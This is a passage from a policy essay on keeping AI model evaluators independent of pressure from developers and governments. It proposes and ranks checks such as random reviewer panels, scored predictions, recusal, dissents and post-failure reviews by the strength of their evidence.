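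Much of the pressure on AI evaluators does not meet these conditions. METR's staff know what Anthropic and their own colleagues think, and officials at the American center know what answer the White House would like. If the reviewers came from the same circle, an evaluator could satisfy them by agreeing with them. Choosing reviewers at random from a varied panel would make their views harder to guess. Evaluators should also learn about the review before they start testing.

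The finding also complicates the scoring of predictions, because a score depends on the outcome. An evaluator who gets one prediction embarrassingly wrong might defend it or retreat to safe guesses near 50 percent. Publishing averages over many predictions, along with the reasons for each prediction, would reduce the pressure to do either. Most of the experiments involved people, often students, making small decisions in a laboratory, so it is uncertain how strongly the effects apply to professionals who have worked on a model for months.

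### What could start now

Evaluators can adopt several checks on their own. In every model assessment, SecureBio already follows principles that go beyond the AEF-1 standard. Other evaluators could add recusal during job negotiations, signed dissents and dated predictions to their own principles. When they publish results, they could use the Audit Cards checklist of Staufer and colleagues. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers reporting principles for company teams, government agencies and outside evaluators. If all three followed them, their reports would be easier to compare.

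The table ranks the checks by the strength of the evidence for them, strongest first.

| Check | Best evidence | What can start without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Back-checks | A randomized trial of pollution auditors, as part of a package | Repeats that the developer permits |
| Common fund | The same trial, and S&P's switch to charging issuers | A voluntary fund |
| Planted flaws | Blind tests in a forensic laboratory and two exercises with AI models | All of it, with developers' help |
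| Scored predictions | Forecasting tournaments, though not with AI evaluators | All of it |
| Recusal and look-backs | Studies showing favoritism, but little on the remedy | Both, but perhaps not waiting periods |
| Thresholds chosen in advance by others | A before-and-after comparison of medical trials | Evaluators can commit to a threshold before testing |
| Cleared reviewers | Individual cases in air pollution and declassification | A panel the company agrees to |
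| Dissents and appeals | Laboratory experiments and drug regulators' practice | Both, on the evaluator's own findings |
| Post-failure reviews | A mixed record in banking | Reviews that the evaluator and developer accept |

A low rank reflects thin evidence, and the check may still be important. Post-failure reviews come last, but they may be the only way to learn about a danger that every evaluator overlooked. An evaluator that has just failed is unlikely to volunteer for one, so lawmakers would have to give the investigators access to both the evaluator's and the developer's records. They would also need to make the fees compulsory, give the cleared reviewers the final decision on redactions, and protect public institutes from ministers. If they can pass only one of these measures soon, access to the records should probably come first, because the back-checkers, reviewers and investigators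 all need it.
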